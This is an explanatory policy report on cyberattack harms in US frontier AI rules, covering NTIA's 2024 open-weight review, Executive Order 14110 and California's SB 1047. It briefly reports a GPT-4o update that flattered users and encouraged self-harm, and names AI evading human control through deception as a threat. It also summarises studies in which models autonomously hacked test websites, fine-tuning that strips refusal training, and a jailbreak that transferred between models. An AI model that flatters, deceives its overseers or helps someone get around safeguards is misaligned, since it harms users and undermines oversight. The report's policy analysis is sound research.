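# Cyberattack harms in frontier AI laws and open-weight policy reviews

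## How a cyber risk could justify limiting who gets a model

Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have written laws and held reviews to decide what developers of the most capable AI models must do before releasing them. Cyberattack is one of the harms they consider. A model that can write and analyse software can also help someone break into it, and if that help is large enough, a government might limit who can obtain the model. The limit would also restrict lawful users, including people who defend computer systems. Whether it would work depends a good deal on how the developer distributes the model.

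### Open and closed models

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Training sets their values by running the model over a vast number of examples, and it is the expensive part. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 series at around $6 million. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model on their own or rented computers without paying to train it.

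The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer may not publish the training data or code, so "open source" is often the wrong term. Some arrangements fall in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers.

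A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. In March 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who filled in a form, and they soon leaked to the public. The French company Mistral AI distributed one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point that anyone could shut down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. Halting downloads can still slow the spread of a model, although copies already on private machines keep working. NTIA, the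 US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed in its 2024 review of open-weight models that the largest models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request is more likely to succeed.

Publication also removes most safeguards against harmful use. The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate filters on its inputs and outputs, monitors accounts for signs of abuse and bans users. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filtering and banning require control over access, so the developer cannot impose them once the weights are public. Refusal training stays in the weights, but fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can remove it. The Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* estimates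 that a few dozen examples and some minutes of work can defeat even defences built to resist tampering.

The most durable safeguard is to remove harmful material from the training data. The model then never learns it, and an attacker has to teach it from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute, with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that this filtering could resist malicious fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. However, much of the encouraging evidence concerns biology, and filtering is unproven for cyber risk. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether it can work where a dangerous skill is closely tied to a useful one, as offensive hacking is to defensive security.

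### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw. Attackers and defenders look for vulnerabilities in the same way, but attackers then write exploits and defenders write patches. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to worry about all of them. Defenders, though, can examine their own systems from the inside, and if they have better tools than attackers, they can search for flaws first.

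Limiting access to a model can give defenders time to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws, and kept it from the general public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Disclosure can help attackers by telling them where to look, but the share of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the benefit came from the extra flaws that defenders found before anyone exploited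 them, not from fewer attacks.

This is good evidence that a strong model can help defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing one, because the defenders in this case had a head start that open release would have removed. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) also points out that a fix that stops the original exploit may fail against the next attack. Mosk could observe when vendors issued fixes but not whether users installed them.

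### What counts as a restriction

The simplest restriction on distribution is a ban on publishing the weights. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* describes several others. A government could control exports, require firms that receive the weights to hold a licence, limit access even to the API, or require its approval before a release. It could also mandate a staged release, in which access widens as the developer learns how people use the model. Some developers already stage releases voluntarily. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes the staged release of the model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access and an API followed, and the full weights came out last.

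If ordered to recall a model, a developer can withdraw a closed one within hours but can only stop distributing new copies of an open-weight one.

A duty of care is harder to classify. It does not explicitly ban anything and only requires the developer to take reasonable precautions against harm. However, those precautions could include preventing misuse by strangers who have modified the model, or keeping the power to shut down every copy. A closed developer can attempt both, but Kapoor and colleagues call responsibility for downstream use "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet. A duty that nobody can meet after publishing a model amounts to a ban on publishing it. Whether a duty of care has this effect depends largely on whose copies the developer must answer for and which precautions the law accepts as reasonable.

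Duties to test a model, report incidents or disclose results are different from limits on who can get the model. They cost money and may embarrass a developer into caution, but they still allow it to release a model after publishing an alarming score for hacking ability. The difference is whether a bad enough test result would legally require the developer to hold the model back.

NTIA also recorded the objections that restricting access to models hampers outside research on them, including safety research, and achieves little if other countries let their developers publish equally capable models.

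### Marginal risk, worked through

Cyberattacks were common long before language models, so the total amount of cybercrime is a poor measure of any one model's effect. Most analysts look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools and models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this measure for harms such as cyberattack, which AI makes worse but did not create. It adds that the increase should be stated in absolute terms. A five per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is many more deaths than a five per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

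Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step procedure and tried it on one cyber threat, the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Their reasoning, as of February 2024, was as follows.

1. Identify the threat and who poses it. Here it is the use of software to find flaws automatically, by anyone from a lone hacker to a state.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. It was already substantial. Attackers had long used fuzzers, programs that feed malformed input to software until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins.
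3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own code, arrange protection in layers so that one flaw does not open everything, and pay outsiders bounties for reporting bugs.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability discovery with one. They also showed ChatGPT, a closed system, and the open-weight Llama 2 the same piece of code containing a real flaw, and both spotted it.
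5. Ask how easily society could defend against any new risk. Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzer and helped Google explain what suspicious files do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis supposes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, that they will invest in using them, and that growing capability will not drastically shift the balance between attack and defence.

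They concluded that the marginal risk was low for the discovery of software flaws, but they did not assess the writing of malware, which they say needs its own analysis. The same procedure showed a considerable marginal risk from open models when applied to sexual images made of people without their consent. When they examined an earlier warning about malware, by Seger and colleagues in 2023, they found no account of how common such attacks already were and no comparison with closed models or the internet. Those omissions leave the danger unproven, but they do not show that open models are safe.

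The low rating given in 2024 is now out of date at the sixth step. Mythos Preview can find a flaw and produce a working exploit with little human guidance, which goes well beyond Llama 2 recognising a mistake in a short passage of code. Open-weight models now follow closed ones within months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's measurements. The rating applied to the models of 2024, so anyone relying on it today would need to repeat the steps.

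Even a complete analysis using Kapoor and colleagues' framework would not settle a release decision. They acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh the risks of openness against its benefits, and that it cannot account for dangers nobody has yet thought of.

### Compared with what?

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. In an invented example, an attacker finds two usable flaws a month with a search engine and no AI, six with existing hacking tools, nine with a closed model whose safeguards block only some requests, and ten with a new open-weight model. The open release then adds eight flaws a month compared with the search engine, four compared with existing tools, and one compared with the closed model.

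Developers' studies of uplift, the ability a person gains from using a model, have typically used something like the first baseline. Uplift measured this way includes everything a competent attacker could already have done with a fuzzer. Existing hacking tools are a fairer comparison for skilled attackers, though perhaps not for beginners who could not operate them.

The comparison with closed models depends on how well their safeguards work. If they worked perfectly, the attacker in the example would find six flaws without the open model, and its release would add four. In practice, people trick closed models into answering, and cyber requests are unusually hard to police because someone who asks a model to find flaws in a piece of code may well be the code's owner. Weaker safeguards on closed models make the added risk of open ones look smaller, but only because the closed models are already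 giving attackers more help.

Another baseline is the open-weight models already in circulation. NTIA included it in its definition, counting a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, other technologies and weights already released. This is reasonable, since withholding a model protects no one if equally capable models are already widely available. But the baseline rises with each release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which a long series of small increases, each acceptable compared with the last, can add up to a large one. Its remedy is to set a tolerable level of risk in advance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparison with earlier open releases as "bad risk management policy".

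Closed models raise the same problem. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. They doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. The moving baseline is the right one for judging what a ban on a particular model would achieve, but it can't show whether the total risk has become intolerable.

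### Three questions for a law or review

A government can mention hacking in a law without letting it affect anyone's access to a model. Three questions bring out the difference.

1. Is cyber harm named? A general reference to public safety may cover cyberattack, but it leaves the matter to whoever enforces the law. A named harm usually comes with a definition, and the definition may be demanding, for instance a minimum amount of damage or an attack on critical infrastructure.
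2. Can cyber harm justify a restriction by itself? Some measures require only testing or disclosure. In others cyber harm may count only in combination with further dangers, such as biological weapons. A duty of care needs a closer reading here, for the reason given above.
3. On what evidence? Test scores, experiments on uplift and records of real attacks support different conclusions, and each needs a stated baseline. Timing matters as well. NTIA noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model's weights may arrive only after their release.

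## The 2024 US review of open-weight models

In July 2024 NTIA advised the president not to restrict open-weight models for now. Its review treated cyberattacks as one of two main threats to public safety. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and very little of the evidence it cited on cyberattacks came from tests of open-weight models.

### Hacking in the 2023 executive order

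President Biden had ordered the review nine months earlier in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order covered subjects from immigration to copyright, and it created a category called "dual-use foundation models". These models had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, suit a wide range of uses, and perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, evading human control through deception, and "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation".

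The word "or" joined the examples, so hacking ability alone could bring a model into the category. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to reach the dangerous level, even if its developer had added safeguards. Both rules suited open-weight models, because users can retrain them and remove their safeguards. The cyber example was still narrow enough to exclude a model that only wrote convincing phishing emails.

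Developers of models in the category had to tell the Commerce Department how they protected their weights from theft and what their safety tests had found, including any tests of whether the model could discover software flaws and write exploits. They could still release whatever models they liked. Until the department set its own criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Biden set no lower threshold for models that specialised in hacking.

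The order left the treatment of open weights undecided and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy. NTIA (2024) published its request for comment in February, received 332 responses and held two public events.

### The cyber passage, claim by claim

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considers only marginal risk, but NTIA cautioned that having one unsafe model on the market does not make it wise to release another. Following the order's definition, NTIA also excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, though it admitted that parameter count was a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was under the limit, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

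The passage on cyberattack is about a page long and covers four kinds of attack. NTIA hedged most of its claims with "could" or "may".

**Social engineering** means tricking people into giving up passwords or access. NTIA wrote that open models could clone voices and produce phishing emails automatically, and that this might be the most significant added cyber risk in the near term. The order's cyber example did not cover social engineering.

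NTIA wrote that attackers could use open models to create malware such as viruses, ransomware and Trojans (malicious programs disguised as harmless ones). The only real case it cited was a report that criminals had used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. The main text says Llama 2 "may have helped" them, but the footnotes on NTIA's *Public Safety* page say it "has already helped" them.

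For automated discovery and exploitation of flaws, NTIA relied on an experiment with GPT-4, a closed model, and on a British intelligence assessment. It also suggested that attackers could fine-tune open models on hacking tasks, and cited a second experiment with GPT-4. But the researchers in that experiment gave existing models tools and instructions, and did not fine-tune them.

An attacker could use an open model against other AI models, by generating text that corrupts their training data or prompts that trick a closed model into revealing private information. Open weights help because the attacker can experiment on a private copy without anyone watching. NTIA mentioned a method of defeating Llama 2's safeguards that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. This was the most specific link it drew between open weights and a new danger, although the danger was to AI safeguards rather than to other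 systems, such as a hospital's network.

NTIA also warned that wide release might multiply attacks until law enforcement could not keep up, and gave no source for this.

NTIA concluded that the marginal cyber risk "remains unclear" and probably differs by type of attack and by the attacker's existing skill. Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so language models might only continue the trend. Like Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA pointed to the free tools and closed models that attackers already had, and it repeated their argument that attackers whose methods worked might not bother to learn new ones. These are sensible reasons to doubt that open models had made much difference by 2024, but they don't measure that difference.

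### What the experiments found

The cyber passage relies on tests of open-weight models from only two sources. Kapoor and colleagues showed Llama 2 a single piece of code, and one group at the University of Illinois ran all the other tests.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, set up 15 websites isolated from the internet, each with a different vulnerability. Some vulnerabilities were simple, such as a form that let a visitor type commands into the site's database. Others required a chain of steps, and one attack took GPT-4 an average of 44 actions. The researchers connected each of ten language models to software that let it operate a browser, run commands and read six public documents about web hacking. They told each model to hack the site without saying what the flaw was. A model had five attempts of up to ten minutes each, and one success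 was enough, since a real attacker needs to get in only once.

In their second study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), the researchers reproduced 15 one-day vulnerabilities in real software. These are flaws that have become public but that some users have not yet patched. One allowed a type of attack that thieves had once used to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. This time the models could read the public description of each flaw.

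| Models | Websites hacked, of 15 | Success per attempt | One-day flaws exploited, of 15 | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11 | 42.7% | 13 | 40.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 2.7% | 0 | 0% |
| Eight open-weight models | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

GPT-4's results depended heavily on help. Without the hacking documents and detailed instructions, it broke into only 13% of the websites. It was also much better at using known flaws than at finding new ones. Without the public descriptions, it exploited one of the one-day flaws instead of 13, although it correctly identified a third of the flaws. On about 50 real websites that looked old and neglected, it found one flaw, on a site that held no personal data.

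Even so, GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven one-day flaws that became public after its training data ended, so it was not relying only on what it had memorised, though it could search the web. The paper put the cost at about $9 per successful exploit, against $25 for a human expert, and stressed that the figures were rough. Two existing tools, Metasploit and the scanner ZAP, found nothing when tested, but that comparison is weak because several of the flaws were of a kind the tools could not examine.

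NTIA quoted the website study as evidence that "some closed-weight foundation models" could hack on their own. It left out the result for open-weight models, the subject of its review. All eight open-weight models had failed every test in both studies. They included Mixtral 8x7B, which NTIA elsewhere gives as an example of a dual-use foundation model with open weights. Four of the others had about 7 billion parameters, too few to meet the review's definition of such a model.

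These results favoured open release under NTIA's test of marginal risk. The model that was best at hacking was closed, and Fang and colleagues found that OpenAI's service did nothing to block the attacks, so a criminal in early 2024 would have gained more from an OpenAI account than from downloading Llama 2.

However, zero out of 15 does not show that the open models were harmless. Many failed because they could not use the browser or the command line properly, and the researchers had built their system around OpenAI's tools. OpenChat 3.5, a small open model, tried the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time but could not adjust when the website responded. An attacker could fine-tune a model to fix such weaknesses. The researchers expected open models to become capable of hacking websites "with further tuning", and urged developers of both open and closed models to think carefully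 about release.

### Intelligence and a criminal case

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an assessment of how AI would affect cyberattacks over two years. Drawing on classified intelligence, industry knowledge and academic research, its analysts judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks. They expected attackers to gain most in social engineering and in reconnaissance, the study of a target before an attack.

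The estimated uplift varied by attacker. Novices would gain a good deal in phishing, though from a low base. In writing malware and exploits, organised criminals and moderately capable states would gain only minimally, while there was a "realistic possibility" that the most capable states would gain. Highly capable states might hold enough malware to train a model that could evade security filters.

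NTIA quoted the analysts' view that any limited uplift in finding and exploiting flaws would go mainly to people who were already skilled. But the analysts also listed a "moderate uplift" in malware and exploits for novices in their table. These views may be compatible, because the analysts expected skilled groups to pass AI tools on to less skilled ones. Still, NTIA's quotation made the threat from novices look smaller than the full assessment did.

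For a decision about open weights, the assessment's larger limitation is that it covers "publicly available AI models" in general, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. It supports the claim that AI helps with phishing, but it doesn't show whether publishing weights would make phishing worse. The analysts also assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in AI during the period.

The Llama 2 case came from CrowdStrike, a US security company. In *Cybercriminals are using Meta's Llama 2 AI, according to CrowdStrike*, an article for the technology site ZDNET, Ray (2024) reported that the criminal group Scattered Spider had used the model to write scripts for PowerShell, a Microsoft tool for automating tasks. The group then used the scripts to download employees' credentials from a North American financial firm. According to Malware News's summary of the article, parts of the code matched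 the style of language-model output. Style is a reasonable clue that a model wrote the code, but it would not easily show which model.

CrowdStrike did not present the case as typical. CRN's *5 Big Things To Know From CrowdStrike's 2024 Threat Report* quotes the company saying generative AI was "rarely observed" supporting malicious operations in 2023. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CRN that attackers were experimenting with simple requests, such as a script to list the accounts in a company's cloud system, not malware or exploits. A closed chatbot could probably have written the same scripts. The case is evidence that criminals would use an open-weight model if one was available, but it gives little indication of how much the open weights helped them.

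### The cybersecurity agency's comment

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told NTIA that it saw significant value in open models. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, by Cable and Black of CISA, explains why. It separates harms that the person running a model wants, such as a cyberattack, from harms that this person is trying to avoid, such as a security hole in a model that a power company uses. Developers can do more about unwanted harms because the user also wants to prevent them. CISA accepted that malicious users would get round many protections, and argued that the best defence against cyberattacks was to write software without the most common kinds of flaw.

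Its case for openness drew on a decades-old debate among security experts about whether to publish tools that help both attackers and defenders. According to Cable and Black, most experts now think that defenders gain more, partly because attackers often get hold of such tools anyway.

That reason is weaker for large language models. A few skilled people can write a hacking tool, but Meyers thought criminals were unlikely to train their own language models because of the cost. If he was right, withholding a capable model's weights would deny attackers something they could not build themselves, at least until another developer published a similar model. CISA's comparison also draws on tools that people had to operate, and it included no tests of models. Experience with those tools may not apply to a model that can plan and carry out an attack.

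### Benefits for defenders

NTIA weighed these risks against several defensive benefits. A hospital or bank can use an open-weight model on its own computers to examine sensitive data without sending the data to another company. Security teams can adapt the model to a particular system and shrink it to save money. They can also test their defences by using it to simulate attacks, which works best if their models are as good as the attackers'.

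The evidence for these benefits was no better than the evidence for the risks. NTIA's main example was Security-BERT, a model that detects network threats, which NTIA acknowledged was too small to count as a dual-use foundation model. To support its claim that open models could help defenders find flaws at scale, NTIA cited papers on subjects such as fake news and watermarking, none of which concerns flaws in ordinary software. A nearby footnote includes more relevant work on using language models as fuzzers. NTIA also conceded that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally, where open weights make less difference.

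### What the commenters wanted

According to NTIA, most commenters agreed that marginal risk was the right measure. They disagreed about what the government should do while that risk remained uncertain.

GitHub (2024), the platform where many open-source developers share code, wanted the government to gather evidence before deciding whether it needed any policy. MLCommons, an industry group whose members include both open and closed developers, argued that developers' ability to publish weights is necessary for AI safety. The Computer & Communications Industry Association told NTIA that open models are easier to understand and test.

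On the other side, the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. It also asked for better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final" once the weights are public. Its example came from biology. Within a month of the release of Evo, an open model for working with DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans. NTIA accepted the general point about fine-tuning, which also applies to hacking, but it had no comparable cyber example.

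It was also uncertain how long open-weight models would take to match leading ones. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2024) suggested that rising costs and greater secrecy might lengthen this lag. A longer lag would give the government more time to react. In later government tests, the lag was a matter of months.

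### Why NTIA decided against restriction

NTIA compared three options for the government: restrict the weights of some models, monitor the risks while preparing to act, or accept and even subsidise openness.

The argument for restriction was that it could keep powerful models from criminals, terrorists and rival states. But NTIA argued that restrictions could also slow research and drive investment and skilled workers abroad. Some commenters maintained that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held that it protects open-source software. NTIA did not try to settle that question.

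Promoting openness would burden developers least. But NTIA thought it would leave the government less able to anticipate new dangers, and that anyone "from foreign nations to amateur technologists" could obtain a model with novel cyber or biological capabilities.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* states that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time". NTIA found the evidence too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and added that a ban would cut off some of the research needed to find out. It therefore chose monitoring, though it recognised that this would cost public money and could force companies to disclose sensitive information.

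This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a restriction. That is a reasonable default for most technologies, because a government that waits too long can usually correct its mistake. It is riskier for open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. NTIA recognized this problem and proposed monitoring closed models for early warning. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a new ability appearing in a leading closed model and in an open one. During that time, the government could test the closed model, decide whether the ability was too dangerous to release openly, and act before open models caught up.

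The results from Fang and colleagues were this kind of warning. GPT-4 could exploit known flaws and open models could not, so the period before open models caught up had already begun. NTIA did not estimate how long that period would last or say what the government should do when an open model matched GPT-4's score.

### When it would reconsider

NTIA proposed that the government choose indicators to track for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator, and list possible responses in advance. Once an indicator passed its threshold, officials would consider acting if the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. They could then restrict access to a model, for instance by requiring hosting websites to remove its weights. NTIA wanted officials to have "significant evidence of risk" before restricting access, and to check first whether a measure not aimed at the model,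 such as improved filters for phishing emails, would work better.

Because the government would assess each risk separately, cyber harm could in principle have justified a restriction by itself. But NTIA set no cyber indicators or thresholds. The only worked example, in an appendix, concerns an individual who uses a model to make an unspecified weapon. Its two indicators are how much education the person needs and how hard the materials are to buy. In the example, if someone with a master's degree could make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the model or the materials. If making it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government should do nothing.

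NTIA meant this only as an illustration, and half of it would apply to hacking. Officials could track whether an attack needs an expert, a student or an ordinary adult. But hacking has no equivalent of the materials, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. A cyber version would need a different second indicator, perhaps how quickly organisations patch their systems, and different responses.

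### Cyberattack compared with biological and chemical weapons

NTIA gave cyberattacks and CBRN weapons equal standing as the two threats to public safety. It stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with CBRN weapons than information on the internet, and that an attacker would still need laboratory equipment, skill and materials. It said only that the added risk of cyberattack was unclear. But it could point to at least one reported crime, so the evidence of present harm was slightly stronger for cyberattacks.

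The government nevertheless planned more for biology. NTIA used a model trained on biological data as its example of how restrictions might help. Biden's order had also called for a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity and for screening of synthetic DNA purchases. The order's main programme on AI-assisted hacking was defensive, with the Defense and Homeland Security departments directed to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government systems.

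The potential scale of a biological attack may justify some of this difference, although NTIA did not make that argument. NTIA also credited open models with helping people defend against cyberattack, but its public safety chapter lists no matching benefit for defence against biological or chemical weapons. One objection to restricting open models to prevent hacking was therefore that it could also weaken cyber defence, and no equivalent objection applied to restrictions aimed at those weapons.

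### After the order's revocation

NTIA's recommendations were advice to the president and had no legal force. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks it had described. Six months later, in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110. A follow-up order, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, required White House advisers to look for actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new administration's policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so.

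NTIA's early warning depended on test results from closed models, and the revocation removed the basis for the reporting duties that would have given officials those results. NTIA does not appear to have published any cyber indicators or thresholds before the revocation. Government bodies later tested open-weight models for hacking ability, but outside the system NTIA had proposed and with no agreed score at which the United States would consider a restriction. An official cyber threshold returned only in June 2026, when a new executive order called for what the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as a classified benchmarking process.

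## California's SB 1047 and its $500 million cyberattack clause

While NTIA was reviewing open-weight models, California's legislature was considering a bill that could have stopped developers from releasing some of them. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, the state Senate passed an early version 32 to 1, and both houses passed the final text at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against harms including cyberattacks. It would have made releasing a model illegal if the model posed an unreasonable risk of a large enough cyberattack, even if it posed no other risk. The bill's supporters offered much less evidence about hacking than about biological weapons.

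### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The first version, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), used the term "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if people could use it to cause any of four kinds of harm, and if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", meaning one of the very large models the bill applied to. The cyber harm was at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones. The other three were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and threats of comparable severity.

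The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection substantially amended the bill in June. It replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" and added mass casualties to the cyber clause, so that an attack that killed many people but did little financial damage would count. The committee's hearing analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), sets out the amendments and the reasons for them.

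The committee also removed the words "significantly more difficult". It worried that if a robot went on a stabbing spree, the maker could argue that the harm was no harder to cause without AI, since anyone can pick up a knife. Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee that they had only wanted to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee wrote a narrower exclusion for publicly accessible information. It called this "imperfect", partly because some of the information online might have come from another advanced AI model.

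Wiener made further changes before the final vote, including some that open-model developers had asked for.

| | February 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Hazardous capability | Critical harm | Critical harm |
| Size of cyber harm | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage |
| The model's part | People could use it to enable the harm | It causes or enables the harm | It causes or materially enables the harm, by conducting the attack or giving precise instructions |
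| Comparison with a world without the model | Harm must be significantly more difficult without a covered model | Publicly accessible information does not count | Information an ordinary person could reasonably find does not count, nor does harm the developer did not materially enable |

### The final clause, element by element

The final text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). An attack had to satisfy all four main elements of its cyber clause.

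The attack had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill did not define "mass casualties" or specify whether "damage" included lost business as well as broken equipment. The dollar figure would have risen with inflation from 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, supported the bill but called this threshold "remarkably high" and wanted to remove it for cyberattacks. The institute thought developers would find the amount extremely hard to assess in early tests. This concern was reasonable, because a test can show whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but the cost of a real attack also depends on whom the attacker chooses and how quickly the victim restores its systems. The legislature kept the figure, and neither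 committee's analysis explains where it came from.

The clause covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as assets, systems and networks, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The definition did not list industries, so although a power grid or water system would clearly qualify, whether a large retailer would is debatable.

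The model also had to be "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" the attack. A general explanation of ransomware would not meet this test. Working exploit code with directions for use probably would, although the bill did not define "precise". Phishing emails, which had worried NTIA, would probably not meet the test, because a persuasive email is one component of an attack rather than instructions for carrying it out.

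Finally, the model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. The legislature added the word "materially" in August and did not define it. Nathan Calvin, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the original developer was not meant to be responsible if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the attacker would not have caused the harm without it. A related exclusion applied when a model was combined with other software, such as a hacking tool, but did not materially add to that software's ability to do harm.

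Any one of the bill's four critical harms was enough, so a model that posed no biological danger could still fall under the bill because of hacking. Two of the other harms could also cover some cyberattacks outside the cyberattack clause. One was mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. The other was a catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

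### Public information and marginal risk

The exclusion for public information only loosely resembles a marginal-risk test, though the sponsors described it as one, writing that the bill "only includes marginal risks".

SB 1047's exclusion covered only information. If an attacker used something a model had repeated from a public website, the resulting harm would not have counted. But if the model carried out the attack itself, its developer could not have used the exclusion just because a free tool such as Metasploit could have done the same. The developer would have had to argue instead that the model had not materially enabled the harm.

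The exclusion also depended on what was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". A professional criminal can find and understand far more than that. Calvin gave the example of an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers. If someone used it to release a bioweapon, that would still count as a critical harm. A similar case in hacking might be a model that assembled scattered technical documents about an industrial controller into a working attack. The exclusion would not apply, even though a professional could perhaps have done this without help and the model would therefore add little to the risk from professionals.

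Under SB 1047, information did not count as public just because a rival's covered model gave the same answer. NTIA's definition of marginal risk, by contrast, had taken rival models into account. SB 1047's rule would have prevented each release of a covered model, a category limited to the largest models, from raising the baseline of public information for the next one. Smaller models, which the bill did not cover, could still have raised it.

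The February wording was closer to a marginal-risk test because it compared how hard the harm was to cause with and without a covered model, whatever kind of help the model gave. The August amendments restored part of that comparison through the rule on causation. If a court asked whether the attacker would have succeeded anyway, a developer could point to existing hacking tools, or even to a competitor's covered model. That last argument is hard to reconcile with an exclusion that ignored other covered models, and the bill did not say how courts should do so.

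### How the bill could stop a release

Until 2027, a newly trained model was a covered model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar amount. The Assembly committee estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power in the threshold, so the bill was about models that nobody had yet released.

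The first version had no dollar threshold, and it covered cheaper models that were likely to perform as well as one above the limit. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell what this meant in practice, and by June the performance test was gone. The change made the bill easier to apply, but a developer that built a model with the same hacking ability for $60 million would have had no duties under it.

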